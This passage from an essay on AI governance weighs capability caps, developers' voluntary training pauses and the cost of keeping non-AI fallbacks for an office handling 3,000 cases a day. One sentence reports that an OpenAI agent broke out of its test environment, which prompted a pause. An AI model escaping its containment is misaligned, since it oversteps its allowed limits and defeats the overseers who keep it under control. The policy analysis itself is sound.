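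In Collingridge's terms, this is an attempt to act while control is still easy. Nobody relies on a model that doesn't exist yet, so a limit takes nothing away from users. Developers can easily raise a limit that proves too strict, but lowering one would mean taking away a stronger model that people already use.

The proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a fair description of the proposal until someone gives a number for the first limit, but it is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when someone proves a safeguard works can still hold a developer back.

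Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it leaves out much of what makes models capable and developers could game it. He also argues that a cap would push developers towards *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

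Evidence from existing models supports him. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Using models that anyone can download, Vladimir Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability among models with the same perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, two years under a cap would produce roughly as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially if a cap led developers to put all their effort into the later stages of training.

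A cap that halves the pace could still be worth having, because it would give people twice as long to learn about each level of capability, though whether they learned anything would depend on how they used the time. Anthropic has tried a simpler kind of delay. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Constantin reports that OpenAI also stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, when an agent broke out of its test environment, and that the company called the pause "a real competitive cost". These cases suggest that developers will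 stop on their own for a few weeks, but a lasting limit would require them to stop for far longer.

A strict limit on the capability of AI models would not limit dependence on them. The office whose 20 staff handle 3,000 cases a day could lose its skills and old methods even if it never used anything more capable than the models of 2026.

### Paying for a fallback that nobody uses

A fallback also adds complexity. It needs trained people, drills and rules for when to use it, and DORA has added registers, tests and a new layer of supervision. Full protection would be far too expensive for the office, as the table shows. The table uses the earlier assumptions that one person can decide ten cases a day without AI and train two others a year.

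| What the office keeps up | Extra staff | Cases a day if the AI stops | Years to train 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and only two staff remember the work | 0 | 20 | 4.6 |
| All staff spend 5% of their time working without AI | 1 | 210 | 2.4 |
| People always decide 5% of cases by hand | 14 | 340 | 2.0 |
| Enough staff to replace the AI at once | 280 | 3,000 | 0 |

The first extra salary provides most of the benefit. It adds 190 cases a day to what the office could handle in an emergency and shortens a full recovery by more than two years. The next 13 salaries add 130 cases a day and shorten recovery by about another five months. Fallbacks have diminishing returns too, so maintaining a skill is usually much better value than maintaining spare capacity.

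Even a cheap fallback is easy to cut to save money. If the chance of needing it is 2 per cent a year, a manager who abolishes it and leaves after five years has a 90 per cent chance of leaving before anyone needs it. Over 50 years, the chance that somebody will need it is 64 per cent. The saving appears in this year's budget, while a successor or the public bears the loss. Tainter warns about this separation of costs from benefits.

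In 2010 the United States switched off Loran-C, a system of land-based radio beacons that ships could use if satellite navigation failed, saving about $36 million a year. In 2018 Congress called for a new land-based backup for satellite timing signals but did not fund its construction.

A fallback lasts longer if the person who would save money by cutting it can't make that decision alone. Merchant officers kept learning to use a sextant because their licences required it, even if their employers would rather not have paid for the training. A fallback is even safer if people also value it in normal times. Shops keep accepting cash as long as enough customers like to pay with it. A hospital that trains junior doctors to read scans without AI gets doctors who are better at supervising the AI and can take over if it fails.

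A fallback is worth maintaining if losing the technology would do serious harm before people could rebuild the old method, and if the fallback would survive whatever caused the loss. Emergency medicine, payments for food and the control of power grids meet the first condition. A second AI supplier often does not meet the second. Where the harm would come slowly, as when a research group loses its AI assistant, good records and a list of people who know the work may be enough. An office that uses AI to write its newsletter needs no fallback, because a late newsletter harms nobody.

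For the office with 3,000 cases, the decision depends on how many are urgent. With one extra salary, it could handle 210 a day by hand, or 7 per cent. If 7 per cent or fewer come from people who would otherwise go without food or rent, the fallback protects them all for about a twentieth of the payroll. If half the cases are that urgent, the office would need 150 people able to work without AI. Its managers would have to decide whether to pay for them before letting so many people come to rely on a service that only AI can provide.
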